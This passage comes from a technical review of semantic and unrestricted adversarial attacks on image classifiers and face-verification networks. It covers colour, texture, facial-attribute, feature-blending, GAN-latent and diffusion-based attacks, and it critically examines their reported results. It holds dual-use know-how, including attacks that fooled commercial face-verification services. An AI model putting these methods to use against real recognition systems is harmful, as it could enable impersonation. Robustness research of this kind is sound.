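Colour attacks need not shift the whole picture at once. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, tried the hue and saturation search on ImageNet with a chosen wrong label as the goal, and it succeeded 1.2% of the time. Two numbers give little room to reach one particular class out of a thousand. Their own colour attack, cAdv, is a learned edit. It strips the photograph down to its lightness and passes it to a network that other researchers had trained to colour grey photographs. Besides the grey picture, that network takes colour hints and a mask that marks where the hints apply. The attacker adjusts both by gradient until the classifier gives the chosen wrong label:

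$$M^*,X_{ab}^*=\arg\min_{M,\,X_{ab}} J\big(F(C(X_L,X_{ab},M)),\,t\big).$$

Here $X_L$ is the lightness, $X_{ab}$ the hints, $M$ the mask, $C$ the colouring network, $F$ the classifier and $J$ the cross-entropy loss for the target class $t$. The hints and the mask together have three entries for every pixel position, as many as the colour photograph, so a grid search is infeasible. The colouring network keeps the picture plausible because it has learned to put smooth colours inside the outlines of objects.

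When Bhattad and colleagues changed the colouring network's weights instead of its hints, the network no longer kept colours realistic. It turned one road blue, and the classifier labelled the car on it a tench, a fish often photographed against blue water. To prevent this, they divide each picture into eight colour regions and measure how uncertain the network's colour predictions are for each. Predictions are more certain for a road, which is nearly always grey, than for an umbrella, which could be any colour. They then take 50 hints from the true colours of the most predictable regions, usually the top four, so that the attack mostly recolours the others.

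A second attack, tAdv, changes texture. It starts from the photograph and adds texture from the most similar image of the target class by matching statistics from neighbouring layers of a VGG19 network. The objective combines a texture-matching term with a small classification term. It doesn't limit pixel distance, so Bhattad and colleagues stop the attack after one or three rounds of 14 optimization steps.

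On ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, both attacks produced the chosen wrong label at least 98% of the time. Bhattad and colleagues also claim in their abstract that the attacks succeed against an adversarially trained model. The colour images fooled that model in 10% to 19% of cases and the texture images in 2% to 7%, compared with 1.4% for ordinary noise attacks. The defended model still resisted most of the images, although they had been made for ResNet-50.

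They also showed workers pairs of real and edited photographs for three seconds and asked which was real. Workers picked the edited picture as real 43% to 48% of the time for colour edits, depending on how many regions the hints covered, and 41% to 43% for texture edits, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. Fazlija and colleagues consider this one of several studies with human raters that offer no statistically significant insight.

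ColorFool, a later colour attack, still relies on random trials to recolour regions where people accept many colours. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) takes its colours from a library of colour distributions and refines them with the gradients of a substitute model.

Unlike these searches, the face attacks increase or decrease named attributes such as glasses, and they must handle several at once.

### From the attribute vector to the face and back

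Trying ten values for one attribute produces ten images per photograph, and trying every combination of ten values for six attributes produces $10^6$. For 500 test photographs that is 500 million faces, and a computer processing a hundred per second would need almost two months. Ten values is also coarse, since Engstrom and colleagues used 31 for the rotation angle. Each added attribute multiplies the number of combinations, whereas a gradient calculation gives the slope for all attributes in one pass.

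Joshi and colleagues therefore search by gradient. They connect the output of an image generator to the input of the classifier and treat the two as a single network whose only adjustable input is the attribute vector $a$. One round of the attack has these steps:

1. A fixed function $E$ converts $a$ into the format that the generator expects and keeps every attribute within its limits.
2. The generator produces the edited face $\tilde x=G(x,E(a))$.
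3. The classifier computes a score $f_t(\tilde x)$ for each class $t$.
4. The loss measures how far the correct class $y$ is ahead.
5. Backpropagation carries the gradient of the loss through the classifier and the generator to $a$.
6. An optimizer called Adam, with a learning rate of 0.01, changes $a$, and the generator produces a new face.

The search stops when the new face gets a different label or when the rounds run out. The weights of both networks stay fixed throughout, and so do the generator's internal features, which Qiu and colleagues alter in their attack. The loss is a version of one that Carlini and Wagner designed for pixel attacks:

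$$L(a)=\max\Big(0,\; f_y(\tilde x)-\max_{t\neq y} f_t(\tilde x)\Big).$$

The loss is positive while the classifier is right and reaches zero when another class's score equals the correct class's score. Joshi and colleagues print the two scores in the opposite order. With their definition of the symbols, the loss would be zero for every correctly classified face, and the search would have no gradient to follow. Their order is right if the index stands for the class the attacker wants, as in a targeted attack, so this looks like an error in the notation and not in the experiments.

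Step 5 is where the restriction to attributes takes effect. For attribute $j$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j}=\sum_p \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde x_p}\,\frac{\partial \tilde x_p}{\partial a_j},$$

a sum over all pixel values $p$. The first factor is what an ordinary pixel attack would use. The second is the change in that pixel when the attribute moves. A pixel could have a strong influence on the classifier, but if the glasses setting does not affect it, it contributes nothing to the search for better glasses. (For simplicity the formula leaves out the conversion $E$.)

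### Four ways to edit a face

Joshi and colleagues tried the attack with several generators. Three of their set-ups use the Fader Network, which consists of an encoder that compresses a face into a code and a decoder that rebuilds the face from the code and the attribute settings. During training, a third network is trained to predict the attributes from the code, while the encoder is trained to prevent this. Because the code then no longer reveals, for example, whether the face had glasses, the decoder has to rely on the attribute setting. Although the training photographs are labelled only "glasses" or "no glasses", the setting can be varied continuously after training.

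The single-attribute attack uses a network with one such dial. For the multi-attribute attack, Joshi and colleagues trained three networks with three dials each. These networks had to be deeper and wider, and without careful tuning they suffered mode collapse, in which a generator produces much the same output for different inputs. In their supplement, Joshi and colleagues attribute these difficulties to the strong coupling between facial attributes.

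The cascade avoids that training by chaining ready-made networks that each change one attribute. The first adds glasses, the second changes the resulting face's age, the third changes the nose, and the search adjusts all three settings together. Each network rebuilds the face from a compressed code and loses some detail, so the final images are blurrier.

AttGAN, the other generator, removes the requirement that the code exclude information about the attributes. A classifier checks whether the edited face has the requested attributes, and a reconstruction term preserves the rest of the image. Joshi and colleagues found AttGAN's reconstructions more stable. They used a ready-made AttGAN with 13 attributes and let the attack change only five or six of them.

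### What the attacks did to two classifiers

Joshi and colleagues mainly attacked a small network that labels faces as male or female. They trained it on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 face photographs, and attacked it on 500 random photographs from the test set. They report its normal accuracy as 99.7% in the paper and 95.6% in the supplement, a discrepancy too small to affect the results below. A second network of the same design labelled faces as young or old. The table shows the accuracy left after the gradient search and after a search that takes the best of ten random settings. The attack on the age classifier changes gender wherever the attack on the gender classifier changes age.

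| Attributes | Gender: gradient | Gender: best of 10 | Age: gradient | Age: best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 52% | 89% | 70% | 87% |
| Age or gender | 35% | 96% | 61% | 93% |
| Nose shape | 14% | 90% | 48% | 88% |
| Eyeglasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3% | 89% | 12% | 86% |
| Age or gender, chubbiness, pale skin | 1% | 81% | 7% | 85% |
| Eyeglasses, age or gender, smile | 3% | 87% | 28% | 84% |
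| Cascade: eyeglasses, age or gender, nose | 18% | 55.6% | 30% | 68% |
| Cascade: age or gender, nose, eye shape | 20% | 93% | 42% | 68% |
| AttGAN, five attributes | 70.4% | 32.8% | – | – |
| AttGAN, six attributes | 39.4% | 40.4% | – | – |

With one attribute, between 14% and 52% of the gender classifier's answers survived. With three in a single network, only 1% to 3% did. Joshi and colleagues conclude that more attributes make a stronger attack, in line with their theorem on the number of directions. (A sentence in their analysis claims the opposite, that single-attribute attacks are stronger, but it contradicts both the numbers and the explanation that follows it.)

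The cascades fit the rule less well. Both include nose shape, yet they reduced the gender classifier's accuracy only to 18% and 20%, while nose shape alone reduced it to 14%. In principle, adjusting more attributes can only help the attacker, but a cascade also passes every face through two other networks, so it cannot exactly reproduce the nose network's faces. The search also has more settings to get right.

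Joshi and colleagues also attacked a road-scene classifier, using an AttGAN that changes the time of day. They show examples of this attack, such as cars that the classifier labeled as traffic signs.

### When ten guesses beat the optimizer

With AttGAN and five attributes (glasses, age, pale skin, moustache and hair colour), the gradient search left the gender classifier's accuracy at 70.4%. Trying ten random settings per photograph reduced it to 32.8%, so on at least 188 of the 500 photographs, the random search fooled the classifier when the gradient search had not. Joshi and colleagues mention in passing that there is one exception to the optimizer's success, but they don't explain it. The result resembles what Engstrom and colleagues found with rotations, where the gradient search got stuck at poor local maxima that a few random guesses could avoid.

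The exception also undermines the comparison between five and six attributes. Joshi and colleagues attribute a drop in accuracy from 70.4% to 39.4% to the sixth attribute, the eyebrows. But an attacker with six attributes can leave the eyebrows alone and use the ten random settings of the other five, which already lowers accuracy to 32.8%. So even with six attributes, the optimizer missed successful attacks on at least 33 photographs, and most of the supposed effect of the eyebrows may come from the optimizer searching poorly with five attributes and somewhat better with six.

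In the Fader Network rows, the optimizer beats random search by a wide margin. For nose shape, the gradient search fooled the classifier on 86% of the photographs, so each of those photographs has at least one value between −3 and 3 that fools the classifier. Trying ten random values from that range fooled it on only 10% of the photographs, which suggests that the fooling part of the range is usually very narrow. If that part were equally wide for every face that has one, the formula for random guesses would put its width at about 1% of the range, or roughly 0.07.

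Perhaps the strip lies at the end of the range, where a search that keeps moving in one direction would always reach it. The result would then depend heavily on the decision to stop at 3. Or perhaps the random values did not cover the same range as the optimizer. With only one attribute, a grid of 200 values per photograph would have settled the question with a quarter of the computation used for the rotation grid.

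Ten guesses is also a small number. The probability formula contains $q$, the share of settings that fool the model, but not the number of attributes. Random search can therefore still work with six attributes, where a grid becomes impractical, unless the settings that fool the model are rare. A sensible attacker would run both random and gradient search and keep whichever image works, so an evaluator who reports only the gradient result may greatly overstate the model's robustness, by more than a factor of two in the AttGAN case.

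### A pixel budget of 1.74

Joshi and colleagues then compared their attack with attacks that change pixels directly. To make the comparison fair, they gave the pixel attacks an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1.74, the largest pixel change in their multi-attribute attacks.

| Attack on the gender classifier | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Three attributes | 1% |
| One attribute | 14% |
| Carlini–Wagner, pixels | 0% |
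| Projected gradient descent (PGD), pixels | 26.2% |
| Fast gradient sign method (FGSM), pixels | 91.6% |
| Grid of rotations and translations | 41% |

They conclude that semantic attacks outperform FGSM and PGD. That conclusion is unsafe because the budget covers 87% of the pixel range from −1 to 1. The attacker can set any pixel to any value between −0.74 and 0.74, whatever its original value, which is enough to replace the photograph with one of a different person at about three-quarters of the normal contrast. An attacker could turn any woman's photograph into a photograph of a man, and a classifier that is right 99.7% of the time should correctly label most of these pictures "male".

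With such a budget, 26.2% accuracy is a sign that the search failed. According to Carlini and colleagues, an attack without a limit on distortion should eventually succeed every time, if only by turning the picture into a real member of another class, and one that doesn't is being applied incorrectly. A budget of 1.74 is close to no limit. The Carlini–Wagner attack reduced accuracy to 0%, so fooling images exist within the budget for all the photographs. PGD takes repeated gradient steps, and it may have missed these images because the step size was poorly chosen or there were too few steps. FGSM takes a single full-length step along the signs of the gradient, but the gradient describes the loss close to the starting image and is a poor guide to the loss 87% of the range away.

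Success rate is the wrong measure here. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting how much distortion an attack needs when it has no limit, for instance as a median over the test images. PGD would probably need only a small fraction of 1.74 to fool an undefended network like this one. The table shows that an attacker who controls only three attributes can fool the classifier nearly as often as one who can change the pixels freely, which is impressive. It does not show which search method is better. The rotation grid's 41% is not comparable either, because the grid searches a different set of images.

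### Coupled attributes and damaged faces

Some of the misclassified faces may no longer deserve their original label, because attributes can be coupled. If one kind of nose is more common among the men in the training photographs, editing the nose may also harden the jaw or thicken the eyebrows. Some of the 86% of faces that fooled the classifier would then really look like the other sex, and without human labels for the edited faces, nobody knows how many. Coupling also makes it harder to compare attributes. Nose shape may be the most damaging single edit because the classifier relies on noses, or because editing it changes the most other features.

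Some of the edited faces have severe artifacts. The definition by Fazlija and colleagues also requires that people, on average, rate an unrestricted adversarial example as hardly more modified than real photographs. The paper sets the tolerance at 0.2 points on its rating scale. A face with such artifacts would fail that condition even if the classifier misclassified it.

Joshi and colleagues also noticed the opposite case, badly distorted faces that the classifier still got right. They print five of these, infer that networks are immune to significant semantic changes, unlike changes to pixels, and ask whether "naturalness" might be a strong defence. The classifier evidently does tolerate considerable distortion. But the search stops as soon as the label changes, so a face that fools the classifier early is only slightly edited, while a face that never fools it is edited in every remaining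 round, possibly to the limit of the range. Distorted faces will therefore be common among the failed attacks whether or not the network has any special immunity.

Their question about naturalness refers to DefenseGAN, a defence that uses a generator's outputs to protect a classifier from pixel attacks. DefenseGAN can detect noise because the generator cannot reproduce it. A face with added glasses is already a generator's output, and a defence that accepts ordinary faces with glasses would be unlikely to remove the added ones.

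## Searching the internal features of an image editor

The face attacks described so far change only an editing network's attribute settings. In SemanticAdv, Qiu and colleagues use the network to make one ordinary edit, such as adding glasses, and then search over its internal features, the numbers it computes while turning the photograph into the edited picture. The attack succeeds almost every time, even where changing the attribute setting hardly ever works. This difference makes it hard to say how much the attack still depends on the edited attribute.

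### Blending two sets of features

The main target is a face-verification network, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. It turns each photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding, and accepts the pair if the distance between the embeddings is below a threshold $\kappa$. The attacker edits a photograph $x$ of one person so that the network accepts it as a match for $x^{\text{tgt}}$, a photograph of a specific other person. The ResNet-101 network used in most of the tests accepts about one pair of strangers in 1,000 at $\kappa=1.24$, and about one in 10,000 at $\kappa=0.60$.

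The editor is StarGAN, whose attribute settings $c$ are each 0 or 1. Like the Fader Network, it has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder computes feature maps, which are coarse grids laid over the picture, with a separate grid for each of many channels. One attack runs as follows:

1. Flip one entry of $c$, for instance from "no glasses" to "glasses", to get $c^{\text{new}}$.
2. Run the encoder on the photograph with $c$ and again with $c^{\text{new}}$. This gives two sets of feature maps of the same shape.
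3. Blend the two sets with a tensor $\beta$, a block of coefficients between 0 and 1 with one coefficient for every number in the maps.
4. Decode the blend into a face, run the verification network on it and compute the loss.
5. Adjust $\beta$ by gradient and repeat, for up to 200 or 500 steps depending on the threshold.

In symbols, the blended features and the resulting image are

$$f^*=\beta\odot G_{\text{enc}}(x,c)+(1-\beta)\odot G_{\text{enc}}(x,c^{\text{new}}),\qquad x^*=G_{\text{dec}}(f^*),$$

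where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If every coefficient is 1, the decoder rebuilds the original face. If every coefficient is 0, it produces the finished edit. In between, each entry can take its own mixture of the two.

The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal L=\max\{\kappa,\ \Phi(x^*,x^{\text{tgt}})\}+\lambda\sum_{h,w}\Big(\|\beta_{h+1,w}-\beta_{h,w}\|_2^2+\|\beta_{h,w+1}-\beta_{h,w}\|_2^2\Big).$$

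$\Phi$ is the distance between the two embeddings. The maximum keeps the first term constant once the distance falls below the threshold, so the search stops reducing the distance when the network would accept the pair. The second term, with weight $\lambda$, penalizes differences between the coefficients at neighbouring positions $(h,w)$, so $\beta$ tends to form even patches instead of speckle.

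StarGAN copies images imperfectly, so Qiu and colleagues first search for a slightly altered input $x'$ for which the generator's output is as close as possible to $x$, and then take the features from $x'$.

### One slider or a whole tensor

The experiments used 1,280 people from CelebA, each paired with a target, and 17 attributes that leave identity alone, mostly facial expressions and hair colours. For comparison, Qiu and colleagues also ran the attack with a single number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that slides the attribute setting itself from old to new:

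$$c^*=\alpha c+(1-\alpha)c^{\text{new}}.$$

The table gives the success rates against the ResNet-101 network, with the feature layers in the order in which StarGAN computes them.

| What the attacker blends | Accepts 1 stranger in 1,000 | Accepts 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute setting, one number | 0.08% | 0.00% |
| First layer after the last shrinking step | 99.38% | 59.53% |
| Second layer after it | 100% | 98.44% |
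| Last layer before the picture grows again | 100% | 99.45% |
| After the first enlargement | 100% | 97.58% |
| After the second enlargement | 99.69% | 73.52% |

A rate of 0.08% is one pair out of 1,280. At this threshold the network accepts about one pair of strangers in 1,000 without any attack, so the slider did no better than chance. On three other verification networks it succeeded on two to four pairs. Applying the full edit without any search gave exactly the same rates on all four networks, so adjusting the slider added nothing. The full edit itself did almost no better than the original photograph.

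Qiu and colleagues suggest that the feature space works better because it gives the attacker more freedom. Their results support this, but they report only the two extremes, one coefficient or all of them. Runs with one coefficient per channel or per position would show how much freedom the attack needs.

The success rate also depends on a generous counting rule, under which an identity counts as a success if any one of its 17 edits works. This hardly matters at the looser threshold, where a single edit succeeds 99.3% of the time on average. At the stricter threshold, the average falls to 76.6%, and all 17 edits work for only 19.8% of the identities. A Carlini–Wagner pixel attack, with one attempt per identity, reached 100% at both thresholds. Editing features therefore has no advantage in success rate in the white-box setting, and any advantage has to come from how the pictures look and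 whether they fool other networks.

Some attributes give stronger attacks than others. At the stricter threshold, attacks using a slightly open mouth or arched eyebrows each succeeded less than half the time, whereas the success rates for pale skin and glasses fell much less. Qiu and colleagues infer that verification networks are more robust to changes in local shape than in colour. The blending formula suggests another explanation. Changing a coefficient has an effect only where the two sets of features differ, and arching the eyebrows probably changes fewer features than lightening the whole face.

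Results on a second task support this explanation. Qiu and colleagues also attacked a network that locates landmarks on a face, trying to make it place the eyes as if they had rotated by 90 degrees. They measured the remaining distance to the false positions as a percentage of the face's size. Glasses cut this distance from 28.0% to 8.6% and pale skin cut it to 10.7%, but arched eyebrows cut it only to 23.4%. The edits that worked well or poorly against verification networks did the same against this one, which was trained for a different purpose. This suggests that the differences come more from the edits than from what verification networks have learned about shape.

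### Commercial services, viewers and a hardened network

Qiu and colleagues tested the attack in a black-box setting by generating adversarial faces against their own ResNet-101 network and sending them to commercial face verification services, without using any feedback. The figures are for the services as they ran around 2020, at the threshold that wrongly accepts a different person as a match one time in 1,000.

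| Attack | Face++ | AliYun |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 2.04% | 0.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner, pixels | 37.24% | 18.0% |
| StarGAN edit, then Carlini–Wagner | 47.45% | 20.0% |
| M-DI²-FGSM, pixels | 56.12% | 30.0% |
| Feature blending | 67.69% | 36.5% |

Editing first and adding noise afterwards, shown in the third row, trails the blend by 20 points on Face++, so the blend is more than an attribute edit with pixel noise on top. The fairest comparison is with M-DI²-FGSM, which was designed to fool networks that the attacker cannot inspect and trails by less than 12 points. The percentages move in steps of about half a point, so each test probably used about 200 images. With that many images, a 12-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 6.5-point lead on AliYun could be.

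Much of the success comes from making faces pass a stricter threshold than necessary. The faces in the table had to pass a very strict threshold, $\kappa=0.30$, on the attacker's own network. Faces that only just passed at 1.24 fooled Face++ 20% of the time. Transfer between the four laboratory networks nearly disappeared when the attacker and the victim both used the 1-in-10,000 threshold.

In the user study, 77 participants saw an original and an attacked face side by side for two seconds and chose the more reasonable-looking one. Among the overshooting faces, they chose the blended face 39.14% of the time and the Carlini–Wagner face 30.27%, where 50% would be ideal. They chose blends made at the looser threshold 45.42% of the time. The participants did not judge whether the attacked face still showed the original person, so a face that had drifted towards the target would rightly pass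 if it looked reasonable.

Qiu and colleagues tested adversarial training on a small scale, using a network trained to identify ten people from CelebA and to resist pixel changes of up to 8/255. It identified 86.7% of unaltered photographs correctly, 46.7% under PGD and 10% under feature blending. All three percentages are multiples of one thirtieth, so the test may well have used only 30 photographs, with 14 identified correctly under PGD and 3 under blending. PGD also had to stay within the pixel limit, while blending had no such limit. The result agrees with what others found for colour shifts and rotations, but it is weak additional evidence.

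Qiu and colleagues also tested AMI, a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a face's attributes and the network's decision. When set to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary faces, it flagged 8% of the blended faces and 12% of the Carlini–Wagner faces. Flagging a tenth of all faces at random would have worked about as well, so the test shows that the detector was weak, not that semantic attacks are especially hard to detect.

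### Does the edit still control one attribute?

The slider has one degree of freedom, while the blend has as many as there are numbers in the feature maps. For street scenes, Qiu and colleagues give the dimensions. They used a different editor, which draws a scene from a map of its objects, and inserted a car next to a pedestrian. A network that labels every pixel then overlooked the pedestrian, who was still plainly there. The blended features had 1,024 channels on a grid of 16 by 16, so the tensor had

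$$1{,}024\times16\times16=262{,}144$$

coefficients. The picture itself measured 256 by 256 pixels in three colours, which makes 196,608 values. An attacker who blended features had a third more numbers to adjust than one who painted every pixel by hand.

This is arguably still an attribute attack. Every blended number lies between its value for the original image and its value for the edited one, so if the edit changes nothing, the attacker cannot alter the features. In the printed examples, the changes are concentrated around the edited part of the face rather than spread evenly across the picture. The transfer results also show that the decoder turns the blend into something other than ordinary pixel noise.

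But each number in the feature map has its own coefficient, so it can move between its original and edited values independently of the others. Suppose a feature map contained two numbers, $(0,0)$ before the edit and $(1,1)$ after it. A single shared coefficient could reach only the line between these points, where both numbers change together. Two separate coefficients can reach the whole square, including $(1,0)$, where the first number has changed and the second has not. Neither the original image nor the edited one has that combination, and a picture of a person with half-strength glasses might not have it either.

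The smoothness penalty limits this less than it seems to, because it compares coefficients only at neighbouring positions within a channel, not across channels. In the street scenes, a tensor that was constant across the picture within each channel would incur no penalty and still have 1,024 free coefficients.

The evidence better supports the less flattering reading. Adding glasses alone, at full or any intermediate strength, fooled the verification network only as often as chance. The attack fools it with a pattern of partial edits that no setting of the attribute can produce. The attribute determines where the image can change and roughly how the change looks, but doesn't fully specify the change. A proof that a network withstands every strength of glasses would be useful, but it wouldn't cover this attack.

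### Why attribute values were enough for a gender classifier

Joshi and colleagues changed only attribute values, and by changing nose shape alone they fooled a classifier on 86% of their photographs. This rate is so much higher than 0.08% because their attacker had a far easier task. The attack was untargeted and the classifier had only two classes, so any edited face that crossed the single boundary between them counted as a success. In face verification, the edited photograph has to land close to the embedding of one chosen stranger. Adding glasses may well move an embedding a long way, but is unlikely to move it towards that person's.

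Qiu and colleagues kept the setting between the old attribute and the new one, whereas Joshi and colleagues let it range from −3 to 3 when they used the Fader Network. Their code converts a setting $a$ into the pair $(1-a,\,a)$. An ordinary yes-or-no label becomes $(0,1)$ or $(1,0)$, while a setting of 3 becomes $(-2,3)$. The generator then has to produce a nose well beyond anything labelled in its training photographs. This exaggeration gives the attacker a wider range of images to search, and probably explains some of the damaged faces.

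Qiu and colleagues argue that those faces were damaged because the low-dimensional search has to distort the picture badly to succeed. That is plausible, but the two groups used different generators, tasks and ranges, so we cannot tell from their experiments whether this is the cause.

### Faces and digits with no original

An attacker who doesn't need named attributes can search the code from which a generator makes a picture. Song and colleagues did this in 2018 with an AC-GAN, a generator $g(z,y)$ that takes a random code $z$ and the desired class $y$, such as the digit 7. Their contribution is a way to produce unrestricted adversarial examples on demand. The existence of such examples is unsurprising, because their definition also covers ordinary test photographs that the classifier gets wrong.

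The search draws a random code $z^0$ and then adjusts $z$ by gradient to reduce

$$\mathcal L=-\log f(y_{\text{target}}\mid g(z,y))+\frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m\max\{|z_i-z_i^0|-\epsilon,0\}-\lambda_2\log c(y\mid g(z,y)).$$

The first term rewards codes that make the classifier $f$ confident in the wrong class. The second penalizes moving any of the $m$ entries of the code by more than $\epsilon$, because without it the search might arrive at the same picture repeatedly. The third rewards codes whose images a second classifier $c$, trained along with the generator, still assigns to the intended class. For the MNIST digits, Song and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to zero, so only the generator and the short distance from $z^0$ kept the images looking like the intended digit.

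Song and colleagues tested two networks with certified defences, one by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang and one by Kolter and Wong. For each network, they produced 1,000 misclassified images per digit class. Five workers labelled every image, and the majority label matched the intended digit in 86.6% of the images for the first network and 88.8% for the second. According to the certificates, pixel changes of up to 0.1 could fool the networks on at most 35% and 5.8% of digits, respectively.

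The percentages that Song and colleagues print side by side measure different things. The certified figure is a share of ordinary digits. The attack figure is a share of images that had already fooled the network, because the algorithm keeps drawing new starting codes until it finds one that does. Given enough computing time, the attack could still score near 90% against a classifier that failed on only one generated digit in a million. The score measures how reliably the generator produces the intended digit. It did badly on the digit 1, where people agreed with the intended label for only 48.3% and 57.3% of the images.

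Their transfer experiment is more informative, since the search had no access to the networks that were later tested. They took digits that fooled an adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues, kept those that people had approved and gave them to other classifiers. An ordinary ResNet got 92.7% right. The two certified networks got 77.1% and 84.3%, down from 95.8% and 98.2% on normal digits. So the certified networks handled unfamiliar but legible digits worse than a network with no defence, perhaps because they were weaker classifiers to begin with. Song and colleagues note that this does not break the original defences, because the certificates never covered images of this kind.

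People could often tell the generated digits from real ones, too. Shown one of each side by side, they picked out the generated digit 76.8% of the time for one network and 78.2% for the other. Pixel attacks strong enough to reach similar success rates were easier to spot, at 92.9% and 87.6%.

### Style, noise and a claim about certificates

*Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Poursaeed, Jiang et al., 2019) uses StyleGAN, which gives the attacker more control than an AC-GAN. Its layers take style variables $\mathbf y$, which set the larger features of the picture, and noise variables $\eta$, which set its fine random detail. In a generator trained on bedrooms, the styles in the top layers determine the camera's viewpoint, the middle layers the furniture, and the bottom layers the colours and materials. The attacker can therefore choose the scale of the change, although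 the variables are not labelled with attributes. Later attacks search the latents of diffusion models instead.

Each step moves the style by a fixed amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that makes a wrong class $T$ more likely:

$$\mathbf y^{(t+1)}=\mathbf y^{(t)}-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\mathbf y}\,J(F(g(\mathbf y^{(t)},\eta^{(t)})),T)\big),$$

where $g$ is the generator, $F$ the classifier and $J$ its loss. The noise follows the same rule with its own step size. If any wrong answer will do, $T$ is the class that the classifier considers least likely. On scenes and objects from the LSUN collection, style changes needed about seven steps on average and noise changes about four. To attack a real photograph, Poursaeed and colleagues first search for the style and noise that reproduce it.

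Among 4,800 attacked LSUN images, the majority of three workers agreed with the original label for 98.7% of the style changes and 99.7% of the noise changes. Workers took 70.8% of the style images for real photographs, compared with 74.7% of StyleGAN's unaltered output. Poursaeed and colleagues also attacked a gender classifier, but the label check did not include faces. They remark that some of the women's faces became more masculine and some of the men lost their beards, so some of the classifier's answers may no longer be mistakes.

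Training on the attacked images raised accuracy on clean LSUN pictures from 88.9% to 89.5%, though a gain this small needs repeated runs to confirm. Training on pixel noise usually lowers clean accuracy, and Poursaeed and colleagues attribute the difference to the realism of their images. They kept only images that fooled the classifier within ten steps. When they trained on images made by Song and colleagues' method, clean accuracy fell by 1.1 to 1.4 points on three datasets. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021) extends the idea into a full training method, using StyleGAN for classification and another generator, SPADE, for segmentation and object detection.

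Poursaeed and colleagues go further than Song and colleagues, claiming that their attack can "break" certified defences. They tested a ResNet-50 network with randomized smoothing at a noise standard deviation of 0.5. It correctly labelled 63.1% of clean images, 37.8% of images with altered noise and 21.7% of images with altered style. They made the attacked images to fool a different network, Inception-v3, and stopped altering each image once that network misclassified it, so an attack aimed at the smoothed classifier would presumably reduce its accuracy further.

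As with the Shadow Attack, the loss of accuracy does not contradict the certificate. Poursaeed and colleagues report no certified distances for their images, and they say that the attacked images lie far from the originals in pixel terms. Their result shows that smoothing against pixel noise gives little protection from changes of style, which is a good reason to want a certificate for the style changes themselves. They considered it unclear how to define such a defence.

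## Attacks that use diffusion models, text prompts or query access only

Newer attacks replace StarGAN and StyleGAN with diffusion models, which produce better images and can depict almost anything a caption describes. Attackers can therefore create a wider range of images, but it is harder to tell what an attack has changed and whether the image still shows what it should.

### From noise to a picture

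A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in many small steps. During training, a network $\epsilon_\theta$ sees photographs mixed with random noise and learns to predict the noise. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise $z_T$. At each step it estimates the finished picture, then mixes that estimate with slightly less noise than before. The most common version in these attacks, DDIM, uses the rule

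$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-b_t\,\hat\epsilon}{a_t},\qquad z_{t-1}=a_{t-1}\,\hat z_0+b_{t-1}\,\hat\epsilon .$$

Here $\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$ is the noise the network predicts given the caption $c$, and $\hat z_0$ is the current estimate of the finished picture. The picture's weight $a_t$ rises from almost 0 to 1 over the steps, while the noise's weight, $b_t=\sqrt{1-a_t^2}$, falls to 0. In Stable Diffusion, the model behind most of the attacks below, $z$ is a compressed code that a separate decoder turns into pixels. DDIM adds no fresh randomness, so the same starting code and caption always give the same picture. An attacker can run the steps backwards from a photograph to find a starting code that roughly reproduces it.

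An attacker can alter the starting code, the denoising steps, or the prompt embedding, which is the list of numbers into which the model converts the caption.

### A fixed caption and a push at every step

Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025), in *VENOM*, intervene in the denoising steps. The user writes a caption, such as the name of an ImageNet class, and may choose the wrong label $y_a$ that the classifier should give. If the user chooses none, the attack aims for the classifier's most likely wrong class. After each step the decoder renders the half-finished picture, and the attack computes the gradient $g_t$ that would make the classifier more confident in $y_a$. It adds a running average of these gradients to the code:

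$$v_t=\beta v_{t+1}+(1-\beta)\,g_t,\qquad z^*_{t-1}=z_{t-1}+s\,v_t .$$

The step index $t$ counts down from $T$, so $v_{t+1}$ is the average from the previous step. With $\beta=0.5$, half of each push comes from the new gradient and half from the earlier ones. The scale $s$ sets the strength of the push.

Too much pushing degrades the image, so VENOM stops the pushes once the classifier gives the wrong label and resumes them if later denoising undoes the effect. After two failed rounds, it leaves them on. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues measure the benefit with FID, which compares the statistics of a set of images with those of a reference set; lower is better. Switching the pushes on and off in this way cut FID from 32.5 to 14.5 and lowered attack success by less than one percentage point.

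The main test used five generated pictures for each of the 466 ImageNet labels that Stable Diffusion draws recognizably. The attack fooled its target, a ResNet-50, 99.2% of the time. The same pictures fooled Inception-v3 and an MLP-Mixer about half the time, and a vision transformer (ViT) 35% of the time. A second quality measure, LPIPS, compares two images using a neural network's features and is zero for identical images. It averaged 0.058 between the attacked pictures and those generated from the same noise without an attack.

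The transfer rates may overstate the attack's effect, because ResNet-50 correctly labels only 72% of the generated pictures without any attack, even with the filtered labels. If the rates count every wrong answer and the ViT recognizes Stable Diffusion's output no better than ResNet-50 does, the ViT would make most of the errors in its 35% transfer rate without the attack.

Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that transfer rates are hard to interpret, because a fair comparison would require people to remove corrupted images by hand. They conclude that only white-box success rates are reliable. But corrupted images also count as white-box successes, so those rates need the same filtering.

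VENOM keeps the caption fixed during the search. The caption determines the subject of the image, and the attack changes the latent code by following the gradient. VENOM is therefore "text-driven" in what it draws, but the text doesn't specify the adversarial change.

### A push derived from Bayes' rule

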